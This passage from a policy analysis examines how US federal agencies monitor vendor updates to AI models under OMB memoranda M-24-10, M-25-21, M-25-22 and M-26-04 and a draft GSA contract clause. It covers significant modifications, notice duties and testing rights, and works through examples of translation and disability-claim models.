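The value of a correction rate as evidence depends on what the reviewer checks. OPM's narrow reading of "principal basis" keeps hiring tools out of the high-impact category only when officials independently review the underlying record. When officials simply ratify the AI's output, agencies must treat the use as high-impact, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. Officials who read the applications themselves are most likely to notice when the AI gets worse, but the minimum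 practices usually do not apply to their tools. When the practices apply because officials only ratify the output, the officials' agreement is very weak evidence that the AI works.

Appeals come from people with a strong reason to notice mistakes. A claimant knows whether she wrote that she had stopped working, and her appeal can show exactly which sentence the model got wrong. But appeals are a slow and insensitive way to detect a rise in errors. Suppose an agency translates 10,000 letters a month and its rate of serious errors rises from 2% to 4%, adding 200 errors. If a quarter of them lead to a wrongful denial and one in five of those claimants appeals, the agency receives 10 more appeals. An agency that normally receives about 300 a month would be unlikely to notice, because that number varies by about 17 from chance alone. If staff instead tested 1,000 random letters, they would expect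 to find about 40 serious errors, up from about 20.

Claimants also can't report a problem they don't know about, and OMB no longer requires agencies to notify people of adverse decisions that result from AI. Agencies must still give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and may use their existing appeals process. But a claimant who does not know that a machine translated her letter will probably say that the caseworker got the facts wrong. The appeals office will then record a factual dispute, and the people who monitor the translation service may never hear about it. The agency could prevent this by recording in each case file which AI tool was used and, if the vendor discloses it, the model version.

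Agencies must also let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and must use it in decisions about the AI. M-24-10 advised agencies to consider customer feedback when reviewing customer-facing services, and strongly encouraged them to ask for more after significant modifications to rights-impacting AI.

### Arguments for and against the lighter text

The best argument for the 2025 wording is that it lets agencies choose their own review intervals, so they can focus on the systems that change most. A statistical model that an agency built itself and has not altered in four years probably needs less attention than a commercial language model that the vendor updates every few months. An annual review may be excessive for the statistical model and is certainly too infrequent for the language model.

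Reviews also take staff time. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported in April 2026 that the Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact uses. Under an annual minimum, the department would have to complete nearly two reviews a week, each with new real-world testing and outside oversight. Some of the people doing this work could otherwise be approving a tool that detects cancer earlier, and delaying that tool harms patients too.

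Simpler rules may also be easier to follow. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors could struggle to navigate the growing body of AI guidance on top of existing procurement rules, and it describes M-25-21 as a "more flexible, agency-driven model". IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who expected the single high-impact category to be "significantly easier for an agency to figure out". He was referring to which uses the rules cover, though, and officials must still decide what "periodic" means.

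However, OMB had already applied proportionality when it limited the minimum practices to high-impact uses. For those uses, an agency can match its monitoring to the risk only if it knows the risk, and a vendor can change that risk without the agency noticing. An official who chose a three-year monitoring interval for a stable model would have chosen badly if the vendor replaced the model after three months.

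A fixed interval also makes it easier to see when an agency has failed to comply. An inspector general can quickly check whether an agency has reviewed a system in the past twelve months. It is much harder to show that a review was not "periodic" or that a test was "feasible". Anex-Ries told FedScoop that without the minimum practices, some of the government's riskiest tools would lack mechanisms "to validate performance and efficacy". The same worry applies, less severely, to required practices worded so loosely that nobody can tell whether an agency has carried them out.

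In a March 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, asked OMB for more detailed guidance on evaluating and auditing models that contain sensitive information and on measuring AI's effects on privacy, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that GAO's panel of experts identified ten privacy challenges, and that GAO found OMB's guidance fully addressed two and partially addressed the other eight. GAO's report suggests that agencies asked to look for adverse impacts on privacy have too little guidance on how to measure them, though it does not settle how often agencies should review their AI.

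OMB could have addressed much of the concern about proportionality by keeping the annual minimum only for AI that a vendor can change. Agencies can still adopt that rule because each sets its own reassessment schedule.

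## When does a vendor's update count as a significant modification?

A vendor's update counts as a significant modification when it meaningfully changes the AI's impact and so makes the agency's earlier tests, staff training or documents misleading. OMB defined the term in M-24-10 and kept the definition in M-25-21 with minor wording changes, but it made a much larger change to what the agency must do next. M-24-10 required a new review with new tests, while M-25-21 leaves the agency to set its own reassessment rules in the impact assessment.

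### The two definitions

| Part of the definition | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | "an update to an AI application", or to the conditions or context of its use | The same |
| How it may change | "such as" through its functionality, underlying structure or performance | The same examples |
| Effect on people | It "meaningfully alters the AI's impact on rights or safety" | It "meaningfully alters" the AI's impact |
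| Effect on the file | "such that prior evaluations, training, or documentation become misleading" | "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading" |

In both versions, an update counts as a significant modification if it misleads users, overseers or the people the system affects. A significant change in the context, scope or purpose of the system's use also counts.

Both definitions cover changes made by vendors as well as by the agency. An agency that pays for access to a language model cannot alter the model's "underlying structure", so that phrase would almost never apply to purchased AI if vendors' changes did not count. OMB also refers to an "AI application", which is broader than an "AI model", a term M-25-21 defines separately. A vendor can update the application without changing the model, by changing the filters or hidden instructions around the model. Neither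 definition depends on the vendor giving notice, so a significant modification can occur without the agency knowing.

The reassessment rules are less clear when nobody changes the software. If claimants start writing about a new illness that the model handles badly, the AI's impact changes, but the word "update" suggests that somebody changed the system. M-25-21 still requires monitoring to detect changes in context and data, so the agency should find the problem even if the reassessment rules do not apply.

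OMB sets no numerical threshold for "meaningfully", and an improvement can also qualify. An update that halves the error rate alters the AI's impact and makes the old error rate misleading. An improved system is also worth reassessing because some results can get worse even when the overall error rate improves, as happened with the Vietnamese letters in the earlier translation example.

The two texts connect impact and misleading documents differently. In M-24-10, the words about misleading documents follow "such as", so an update could arguably qualify by its impact alone. In M-25-21, OMB moved the examples forward, and the most natural reading is now that the update must both alter the impact and make the earlier material misleading. The difference matters if an agency tests a new model and corrects its file before the switch. Claimants' results then change on the day of the switch, but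 the file is not misleading. M-24-10 would probably still require a review, while M-25-21 might not, which seems reasonable if the advance work was thorough.

If a vendor only renames its product, the AI's impact stays the same, and staff just need to correct the name in the agency's documents. In less obvious cases, the agency could ask whether anything the official relied on when accepting the risk is no longer true.

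### What the agency must then do

Besides the new review, M-24-10 required agencies to "update or repeat", as appropriate, any practices that the modification had weakened. After a model was replaced, an agency would normally have had to update the impact assessment, repeat the independent evaluation and retrain the caseworkers. OMB set no deadline for this work and did not generally require agencies to suspend the AI in the meantime, so even under the stricter memorandum, an agency could have used a new model for weeks while it arranged the review.

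M-25-21 requires the impact assessment to contain "reassessment requirements following significant modifications to an underlying AI system", along with the requirements and processes for "such testing". OMB evidently expects some testing but leaves the details to the agency. One agency might write that no claim goes through a new version until staff have rerun the original tests and the official has signed again. Another might write that staff will consider whether they need to do anything. Both assessments would have an entry for reassessment, although the second would hardly set a requirement.

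OMB also doesn't state that agencies must follow the rules they write. The better reading is that they must, because the official accepts the risk based on a document that describes what will happen when the system changes. Agencies must also update their impact assessments throughout the AI's lifecycle, "as appropriate", and an update is clearly appropriate after a change that has made the assessment misleading.

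OMB would have trouble spotting an agency that did nothing after a vendor's update. Its form for the 2025 inventory has no question about modifications or reassessments. The only date it collects is when the use became operational or the pilot started, and an agency that has since replaced the model can leave that date unchanged.

M-25-21's rules on waivers have a related gap. CAIOs must reassess a waiver after "significant changes to the conditions or context in which the AI is used". This wording does not mention changes to the AI itself, so a new model in the same setting might not trigger a reassessment before the waiver's annual certification.

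M-24-10 applied the same rule to determinations, the findings that a presumed use does not meet the definition. Under M-25-21, the CAIO may revisit a determination at any time but has no express duty to do so after a change. This is a weakness because an update can turn an unregulated use into a high-impact one. Suppose the benefits agency has a tool that only sorts medical records by date, and the vendor adds a button that recommends approving or denying the claim. If caseworkers start relying on its recommendations, the use meets the high-impact definition, even though the agency still has a determination on file that it does not.

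### A stray deadline in the table of actions

In the table of required actions at the end of M-25-21, the deadline for reporting determinations and waivers to OMB appears to be "Annually and 30-days after significant modifications". The body of the memorandum does not tie this reporting to significant modifications. The paragraph that the table cites requires a report within thirty days of granting or revoking a waiver, and CAIOs have to provide determinations to OMB only on request.

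The most likely explanation for the odd deadline in M-25-21's table is a drafting error. M-24-10's table had one row for periodic risk reviews, due "At least annually and after significant modifications", and the next for reports on determinations and waivers, with a thirty-day limit. M-25-21's table has no row for risk reviews, and its odd deadline appears to combine the two earlier ones. OMB's later reporting guidance fits this explanation, because it requires agencies to report waivers within thirty days of granting or revoking them and does not mention modifications.

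Even read literally, the table would not give agencies thirty days to retest a changed model. The row concerns only determinations and waivers, so an agency with neither for its translation service would have nothing to report. If the service does have a waiver, the agency could satisfy either reading by sending OMB a short note within thirty days of a significant modification.

### Three changes to a disability model

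Suppose the benefits agency also buys a language model that reads disability claims and recommends approval or denial. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes deciding benefits claims. The disability model is high-impact by the reasoning in OPM's hiring memo, as MeriTalk describes it, if claims examiners read its recommendation and a summary but not the claim file.

Before approval, staff tested the model on 500 old claims that senior examiners had decided. The model agreed with the examiners on 450 (90%), including 88 of the 100 claims that depended on psychiatric records.

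#### A security patch with no measured effect

The vendor patches a security flaw in its server software. Staff rerun the 500 claims, and the results differ no more than they did between two runs of the old version. The patch is not a significant modification under either memorandum, because the AI's impact is the same and the original test still accurately describes the system. The patch may not count as an update to the AI application at all, since both memoranda apply to functions that implement or rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them.

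The agency should still record the patch. M-25-21 requires monitoring that can detect changes to the system, whether or not they are significant. The security staff may also need to consider the patch under the ATO. A security patch may still be a significant modification. For example, a patch might strip hidden text from uploaded documents to stop people from planting instructions to the model. If it also removes doctors' typed comments, it could change the outcome of claims.

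#### An unannounced filter change

The vendor tightens its filter on self-harm content without telling anyone. Many psychiatric records describe suicide attempts, and the service now drops those pages before they reach the model, which then recommends denial for lack of evidence. If staff reran the test, they might find agreement on only 35 of the 100 psychiatric claims. Overall agreement would fall from 450 claims to 397, or about 79%.

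This is a significant modification under both definitions, even though the model itself has not changed. The application works differently, claimants with mental illness are more likely to lose, and the agency's test results would mislead anyone who relied on them. In M-25-21, OMB's account of risk expressly includes cases where an AI application "silently declines to take an action". OMB's memorandum on buying language models also treats filters as relevant to a model's output. *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists "content moderation and filters" among the controls that some vendors may have to disclose under that memorandum.

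A visible refusal would be a closer case. If the examiner sees an error message when the model can't process a record, she can read the record herself, and the main harm is delay. The change would probably still be significant if claimants with psychiatric conditions waited much longer than everyone else.

The modification happens when the vendor changes the filter, but the agency can respond only once it finds out. Now that OMB no longer requires an annual review, finding out depends on the agency's own monitoring and on any notice its contract requires from the vendor.

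#### A retirement that forces a successor model

The vendor announces that it will retire the agency's pinned version, the fixed release the agency has been using, and offers a newer model. Staff test the new model on the same 500 claims. It agrees with the examiners on 465, or 93%, 15 more than the old model did. It corrects 40 of the old model's 50 mistakes but makes 25 new ones, so its recommendation differs on 65 claims, or 13%. If the agency decides 10,000 similar claims a month, about 1,300 claimants would get a different recommendation.

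That is a meaningful change in impact, and the original test covered a model that the agency can no longer use. Because the vendor has replaced the underlying structure, it would be sensible to presume that the change is significant until tests show otherwise. In principle, a successor could behave so much like the old model that the switch would not count.

Under M-25-21, the agency would turn to the reassessment requirements in its own file. The task is still the same, so the agency could not easily treat the successor model as a new use case, which would need a complete impact assessment before deployment. It could still argue that putting a new model into service is a deployment and so requires pre-deployment testing. The memo's text doesn't clearly support or exclude that argument.

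Here the agency at least has a chance to test before the switch. If its own rules call for reassessment only afterward, it will in effect be testing the new model on the first claimants who use it.

### Testing to find out whether to test

Staff knew that the security patch was harmless because they had tested it. This is a problem for any rule that requires testing only after a significant modification, since an agency often has to test a change to learn whether it is significant. An agency that never tests updates could truthfully say that it knows of no significant modifications.

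The best reply is that the monitoring duties in both memoranda apply whether or not a significant modification has taken place. An agency can therefore run a small test whenever it learns of an update, and keep the full review for updates that look important. If an examiner needs half an hour to grade one recommendation, sixty old claims would take about four working days, compared with more than six weeks for all 500. (How many claims are enough is a separate problem.)

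Sometimes staff can classify a change without testing it. If the vendor announces in its release notes that the service now blocks certain medical content, and the impact assessment describes that content as an intended input, the assessment is already misleading. An agency can also write presumptions into its reassessment requirements. For example, it might presume that a server patch is minor and that every new model and every known filter change is significant unless a test shows otherwise. EU law and medical device rules draw the line differently.

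These replies don't fully solve the problem. A small test can miss a serious fault in an uncommon type of claim, and staff cannot apply a presumption to a change they have not noticed. But the circularity is not a good reason to do nothing, because some of the testing OMB requires does not depend on whether an update counts as a significant modification.

### Small changes that add up

Both definitions refer to "an update" in the singular. Suppose the vendor makes ten updates in a year, and each lowers the disability model's agreement with examiners by 0.6 percentage points. If staff compare each version only with the one before it, they might reasonably call every change minor. But after the tenth, agreement has fallen from 90% to 84%, so an agency deciding 10,000 claims a month gets about 600 more wrong recommendations each month.

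Staff should compare each version with the one the official approved. The definitions support this, since the question is whether "prior evaluations" have become misleading, and the evaluation in the file is normally the original one. A record showing 90% agreement is misleading when the true figure is 84%, no matter how many updates led to the drop. Comparing with the approved version also makes a gradual decline easier to detect, because a test on 500 claims would usually reveal a drop of six points but could not reliably detect a drop of 0.6.

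Judging each update alone would let a vendor avoid reassessment by dividing one large change into ten small ones, which OMB can hardly have intended. It is still a fair reading of the singular wording, since the tenth update did not meaningfully alter the AI's impact by itself. That reading is stronger under M-25-21, where the update has to cause the misleading result. An agency can settle the matter by stating in its reassessment requirements that it will measure changes cumulatively.

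Periodic review should also catch a gradual decline, whether or not any single update counts as a significant modification. According to FedScoop, the Labor Department reviews its impact assessment form on an ongoing basis. Such review helps only if someone compares new results with the original ones. If an official accepts 84% this year and staff treat it as the new starting point, next year's drop to 79% will again look modest. The agency could prevent this by keeping the first test results on file and setting a minimum level of performance that officials cannot quietly lower in later approvals.

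### Who classifies a vendor's change

Neither memorandum specifies who decides whether an update is significant. Under M-25-21, the decision could fall to the CAIO, who sets up the monitoring processes, or to the official who accepts the risk. But the contracting officer may be the one who receives the vendor's notices, and the examiners may be the first to see strange recommendations.

The General Services Administration's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) describes monitoring duties in detail but doesn't assign anyone to read a vendor's release notes and decide whether the approved tests still hold. Under the plan, the chief AI officer measures and monitors high-impact uses, system owners carry out the required practices, and an AI Safety Team assesses use cases. The technology office monitors systems, and project managers report problems to a governance board. Automated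 alerts about departures from compliance standards lead to an immediate review by "relevant oversight bodies".

If nobody else decides whether an update is significant, the vendor's description may settle the question by default, and the vendor has an interest in calling the update minor. The program office also has a conflict of interest, since it would have to do the extra work and may lose the tool in the meantime.

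The official who signed the risk acceptance seems the best person to decide whether a vendor's update is significant, because that official knows what the agency agreed to and is often answerable for the results. To limit the conflict of interest, the original independent reviewer could check any decision that a new model or filter is not significant. M-25-21 allows an agency to name both people in the reassessment element but doesn't require it to name either.

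A written record would also help. OMB requires one when an official decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, but not when an official decides that a new model is not a significant modification. The second decision could have equally serious consequences for claimants. The general duty to keep "proper system and use documentation" is a good reason for agencies to record that decision and the evidence for it.

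### Common commercial products

M-25-21's definition of an "AI system" creates a further difficulty because it excludes common commercial products with embedded AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law-firm alert, highlights this exclusion. It matters because M-25-21 requires monitoring to detect changes to an "AI system" and requires the assessment to include reassessment requirements for modifications to an underlying "AI system".

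An agency might therefore argue that neither duty applies when a vendor updates an AI assistant inside an office suite, even if officials use the assistant to decide claims. The argument has some textual support. GSA (2026) includes a version of the exclusion in its AI directive, which leaves out common commercial products with embedded AI "not primarily used for AI purposes". The same directive separately covers IT systems that process federal data, especially those with integrated AI, so even GSA's exclusion is not a blanket exemption.

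The exclusion should not apply to the disability model. The agency bought it to analyze claims, so the AI is the product itself rather than a feature embedded in something else. The statutory definition also includes tools that integrate AI into an "agency business process", and the agency's claims software fits that description well.

The exclusion is arguably narrower than it looks for the office assistant, because high-impact AI, significant modification and the general duty to test and review "AI use cases" all depend on terms other than the excluded one. OMB also requires agencies to inventory embedded AI and to report a high-impact use individually, even if that kind of commercial tool would otherwise qualify for collective reporting. An official who relies on the assistant to decide a claim has a high-impact use and must test and review it where feasible. The duty to write reassessment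 rules for the vendor's updates is less certain.

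## What must vendors tell agencies about changes to their models?

A vendor must tell an agency whatever its contract requires. OMB addressed M-25-21 to agency heads, so the memorandum requires the benefits agency to monitor for a new model but does not require the vendor to announce one. In separate memoranda on buying AI, OMB recommends notice of some changes but does not require it. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that the whole government can buy from, drafted a clause that would require notice. It took comments on the latest draft until 3 August.

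### Notice and acceptance in the purchasing memoranda

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18; Young, 2024), issued in September 2024, was OMB's first memorandum on purchasing AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) replaced it on the same day that OMB issued M-25-21. A footnote in M-24-18 states that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public". M-25-22 has no such footnote, but it is also an instruction to agencies. Its requirement that vendors "must provide the access and time necessary" for testing binds a vendor only after an agency puts it into a contract.

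In M-24-18, OMB recommended, but did not require, that officials planning purchases make contractors notify "relevant agency stakeholders" before integrating "new AI features or components" into a product under contract. The agency should then use its normal process to decide whether it was managing the risks well enough, "prior to accepting the contractor's proposed integration". OMB evidently assumed that the vendor would wait for an answer, but it did not tell agencies to write a right of refusal into the contract. The only "must" in that part of the memo concerned features that could affect rights or safety, for which agencies had to comply with the rules on such uses.

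M-25-22 weakens the provision on notice and drops the one on acceptance. Agencies "should consider, where relevant," requiring vendors to notify them before integrating "new AI enhancements, features, or components". They "should also ensure, prior to release," that they will comply with M-25-21. An agency can hardly ensure this for a change it hasn't been told about, so the second recommendation only works for agencies that have already asked for notice.

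The notice paragraph in M-25-22 only asks agencies to consider requiring notice from vendors, but two pieces of drafting make it look stricter. First, it appears in a list of subjects that contracts "must include terms" to address. The paragraph's more specific wording should probably prevail, so an agency that considers requiring notice and decides against it would comply. Second, the paragraph begins "As required by Section 3(g)", but Section 3(g) is about a shared library of best practices. OMB probably meant the section after it, on vendors' unannounced use of AI, because other cross-references in the memo are also one letter off. Even that section only requires agencies to decide whether a disclosure term is worth having.

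Neither memorandum makes clear whether a new version of a model already in the product counts. OMB defines a model as a component of an information system, so a replacement model could be a new component, and an upgrade fits the word "enhancements" well. But the paragraph in M-24-18 comes under a heading about determining whether a purchase includes AI, which suggests that OMB was thinking of a vendor that adds a chatbot to existing software. OMB also uses "new version" elsewhere in both memoranda, so it could have used it here. Both texts are even less likely to cover a tightened content filter, since few people would call it a feature or an enhancement.

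The passages that mention new versions concern performance. Under M-24-18, agencies "should consider" requiring vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. Under M-25-22, they are "encouraged" to do so. Such a contract term would protect claimants better than a notice would, because the vendor could not switch to a worse model just by announcing it. But it may be hard to get, because a developer that serves thousands of customers from one model may not keep the old one running for a single agency.

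| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before integration | Officials should require it for new AI features or components | Agencies should consider requiring it, "where relevant", for enhancements, features or components |
| Acceptance by the agency | Agencies should check the risks before accepting the integration | Not mentioned, but agencies should ensure compliance "prior to release" |
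| Standards for a new version, or a return to the old one | Agencies should consider them for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | Agencies are encouraged to require them |
| Model version | Agencies must consider whether the vendor has to supply it, if the vendor has it | Not named |
| Serious AI incidents | Contracts must require vendors to have a process for disclosing them, as far as practicable, within 72 hours or a time that suits the severity | Not mentioned |

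For a high-impact use, the paragraph on notice in M-25-22 may matter less than the memo's statement that contracts "must ensure compliance" with the minimum practices in M-25-21, which include monitoring designed to detect changes to the system. An agency with no other reliable way to find out that the vendor has replaced the model needs a notice term to comply. An agency with good tests of its own could argue that it doesn't need the term, though a notice would still be an easier way to learn of the change than a failed test.

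This helps only if the contracting officer knows that the use is high-impact, and M-25-22 could mislead them about that. It refers to M-25-21 for the definition but paraphrases it as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, whereas M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". M-25-21 should control because M-25-22 defers to it. Still, an official who reads only M-25-22 might decide that a translation tool's output is one basis among several and leave the high-impact terms out of the contract.

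### Rights to test the product

OMB is firmer about testing than about notice of model changes. Under M-25-22, contract terms "must" let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the AI's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every quarter or twice a year. In independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves, and the vendor should not have access to that data.

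An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then watch the process closely and require results "detailed enough for the testing to be independently verified or reproduced, if practicable". This partly fixes a weakness in M-25-21, under which a vendor testing on the agency's data could arguably report only a single percentage. The agency would need the model version and settings to reproduce a test, so it has good reason to ask for both even though OMB doesn't name them.

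Contracts must also describe the vendor's testing procedures, and must not prohibit agencies from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests or what it found. M-24-18 did not limit its protection to internal disclosure, but it covered the agency's own testing methods and results. Under the current wording, if the vendor ran the test, a contract could stop the benefits agency from telling another department that a new version had become worse at Vietnamese.

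An agency with the right to test a model every quarter still has to decide when to test. If the vendor changes the model the day after a test, three months could pass before the next test. With advance notice, staff could save one of the year's tests for the week the new model arrives.

### Contracts that predate the rules

M-25-22 applies to contracts awarded under solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. It also applies when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend an older contract after that date. OMB did not tell agencies to reopen other contracts.

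M-24-18 had set a tighter timetable for high-risk uses. Agencies had to identify their contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by 1 November 2024 and bring them into compliance by 1 December. But these existing contracts did not have to satisfy the section that recommends notice of new features, so an agency could update an old contract in full compliance with M-24-18 and still have no right to be told about a change. For other AI contracts, the 180-day period in M-24-18 ended on 23 March 2025, eleven days before M-25-22 replaced the memo.

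These dates left a gap of almost six months between 3 April 2025, when Vought rescinded M-24-18, and the date his own memorandum, M-25-22, began to apply to new solicitations. Suppose the benefits agency issued its solicitation for the translation service in May 2025 and signed a contract for one year with four one-year options. M-25-22 would apply when the agency exercised the first option in 2026. If the agency had instead signed for five years with no options, M-25-22 might never apply to that contract. The agency would still have to carry out M-25-21's practices, but it would have to negotiate for the vendor's help and probably pay for it.

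M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI. To identify them, agencies should ask whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. This test would probably exclude a word processor that suggests spellings but cover one that staff use mainly for its AI. An agency that buys an office suite for its ordinary functions may therefore have no notice term for the AI assistant inside it, even if officials later use the assistant to decide claims.

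### Disclosures under the "unbiased AI" memorandum

In M-26-04, the memorandum of December 2025 on buying large language models, OMB requires agencies to obtain more documents from vendors, but for a narrower purpose. The memo implements an executive order under which these models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for the following:

- an acceptable use policy
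- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's summary of matters such as training, risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

Agencies that decide they need more can request optional disclosures, which include the vendor's hidden instructions to the model, the outputs its filters restrict, its test results, and any controls added by a company other than the developer. OMB notes that benchmarks comparing performance across languages "will be necessary" in some cases. The benefits agency could cite this when it asks how the model handles Vietnamese. But OMB wants such requests to focus on the two principles, so a vendor might reasonably refuse a request about the accuracy of disability recommendations and tell the agency to rely on M-25-22 instead.

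OMB does not require vendors to update these disclosures when the model changes. In a footnote, it tells agencies they "should similarly consider" requiring updated disclosures when a vendor integrates new enhancements, features or components. So an agency can satisfy the memo with a card for a model that the vendor has since retired. Staff can often download the new card from the developer's website if they know a new model exists.

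Agencies should, "to the extent practicable", add the memo's requirements to existing contracts before exercising an option to extend them. In Lawfare, Hickok criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A model card is also a form of self-evaluation, since the developer chooses which tests to report. It is still useful as a record of what the vendor claimed at the time of purchase, which an agency can compare with later cards.

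### GSA's proposed clause

GSA has tried to turn this advice into contract language. On 6 March, it published the first draft of a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned sellers that the clause would override their commercial terms on AI. After industry objected, GSA held the clause back from the next update of the Schedule, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

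GSA published a rewritten draft on 17 June. Its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), describes the draft as a way to gather feedback before any "deviation and/or formal rulemaking", though some law firms call it a proposed rule. Alston & Bird describe a public listening session on 14 July. If GSA adopts the clause, Schedule contractors will have sixty days to accept it, according to Ramsden and Loring (2026).

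The March draft contained the most useful term for testing. Before replacing a model, a contractor would have had to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government access to both the old model and its successor, for at least thirty days for a major version and fifteen for a minor one. Staff at the benefits agency could then send both models the same 500 disability claims and see where they differed. Thirty calendar days include about 21 working days, in which one examiner spending half an hour on each claim could grade about 336 recommendations. The agency would therefore need two examiners or a smaller test.

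The June draft is more explicit about notice. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes two of its terms. Contractors would have to give written notice at least thirty days before any planned material change, including "adding, replacing, or materially changing" a language model or the companies that develop and run it. They would also have to report a change within seven days of identifying it as materially increasing bias, reducing safeguards, or degrading performance or truthfulness. That report would have to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any new limitations.

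The Coalition adds that a separate paragraph, on model version changes, already requires only "reasonable efforts". A contractor that switched the agency to version 5 might call this a version change, covered by the looser paragraph, and the agency would reply that it was a model replacement, covered by the stricter one. GSA should say which paragraph governs new versions, because they are the changes agencies will see most often.

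The two notice terms might not cover the unannounced filter change from the disability example, which hid psychiatric records from the model. The thirty-day term may not apply if the filter is separate from the model. The seven-day term covers worse performance from any cause, but only after the contractor has identified the change. The contractor would be unlikely to notice that the service had begun to recommend denial for people with mental illness, because another part of the June draft restricts its staff from looking at government data in normal operations. That is a sensible privacy rule, but it means the examiners would probably notice the problem first.

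The clause would also leave out many purchases. It would apply to GSA's contracts, so an agency that buys directly would need its own notice terms. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes exceptions for language models embedded in common commercial products and for those "incidental" to the main purchase, a term GSA does not define. The June draft covers only language models, so it would not apply to a statistical model that scores claims.

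Even where the clause applies, the agency might not know at first which model it has. Unless the contract sets a date, a contractor would have 120 days after starting work to disclose the language models involved. The March draft allowed 30 days after award. An agency should find out sooner than 120 days, because it must test and approve a high-impact use before deploying it.

### Why a security notice is not enough

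Agencies already receive some notices of change through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews the security of cloud services. Agencies rely on these reviews when they grant their own authorizations to operate. When a provider changes an authorized service, it must consider whether the change is significant, which in federal security practice depends on the likely effect on the system's security or privacy. The provider needs approval for some kinds of significant change, and for others it notifies the agencies that use the service.

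OMB's test for a significant modification depends instead on the AI's impact, which can change while security stays the same. A new translation model can run on the same servers, with the same login and encryption as the old one, and still translate worse. Conversely, a provider that moves the old model to a new data center may have to report a significant change even if every translation stays the same.

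Even when a new model leads to a security notice, the notice may not help the program office. It would be written for security staff, who need to know about data flows and access controls, and it does not have to include test results for any particular task. The security staff may also have no reason to send it to the official who accepted the AI risk.

GSA's June draft lists a change in FedRAMP authorization status and replacement of the language model as separate reasons for a thirty-day notice. The draft uses the definition of an incident in federal information security law, so a sudden rise in wrong recommendations would not normally count unless it came from a security failure. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wants GSA to define AI-specific incidents as a separate category. OMB's earlier memorandum M-24-18 went further than the draft by including "unintended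 outcomes that directly result in harms to rights or safety" among its examples of a serious AI incident.

### From the developer to the program office

In M-26-04, OMB acknowledges that agencies commonly buy language models through resellers and other intermediaries, so the seller is often not the company that changes the model. How much an agency can learn depends on the developer's "willingness" to cooperate through these intermediaries.

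Suppose the benefits agency buys its disability model from a reseller on the GSA Schedule. A cloud company hosts the model, and a third company developed it. On 1 March, the developer posts release notes announcing that a new version will replace the current one on 15 April. On 11 March, the cloud host emails its account holders, including the reseller. The reseller takes two weeks to decide that the change is material and writes to the contracting officer on 25 March, who forwards the message to the program office on 1 April. The staff who have to test the model get only 14 of the developer's 45 days' notice, enough time for one examiner to grade about 160 of the 500 claims.

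Every company in this example passed the notice on, but in practice it could stop at any point. The developer might consider the update too small to announce. If it does publish release notes, there might be no one responsible for reading them. The cloud host might describe the update as an improvement to its own service without naming the new model. The host might also add its own filter without the developer knowing, and notice of that change would have to start with the host.

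Notice of a change is likely to stop at the reseller, which may have no technical staff who can tell whether the change is material and has little reason to invite questions about a product it is selling. Under the June draft, a contractor could meet its duty of care either by passing the relevant terms down to the developer, operator and other suppliers, or by getting a signed statement that they have implemented the requirements. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, note that the requirements would reach companies that may not be party to the main contract. But a signed statement that a developer has a notice process does not ensure that the agency is told about any particular change.

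A notice might also fail to reach the agency that uses the model. Under GSA's Schedule, one contracting officer at GSA manages the main contract, while another at the buying agency places the order. The March draft had contractors send the thirty-day notices to the "Ordering Contracting Officer". The June wording quoted by the Coalition refers only to "the Contracting Officer", although the same draft mentions both officers in its requirement to disclose which models a contractor uses. Under a literal reading, a contractor could meet the term by notifying only GSA, which might not know which of the many agencies on the contract use the model to decide disability claims.

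An agency can fix much of this with little effort. It can name a shared mailbox in the order, so that notices reach the program office, the independent reviewer and the contracting officer at the same time. Someone on the program staff can also subscribe to the developer's release notes and retirement schedule. These steps don't catch unannounced changes, but they save three weeks or more of forwarding when a developer announces one.

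### Vendors' objections

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts, so it has an obvious interest in lighter duties, but its main complaint describes the market fairly. Most contractors use or integrate someone else's language model. The large developers sell on standard terms they do not negotiate, and they do not sign separate statements of compliance for each customer's contracts. A reseller may first learn of a new model from public release notes, if the developer publishes any. The Coalition therefore asks GSA to require notice only of changes the contractor knows about or could reasonably discover from what the developer discloses.

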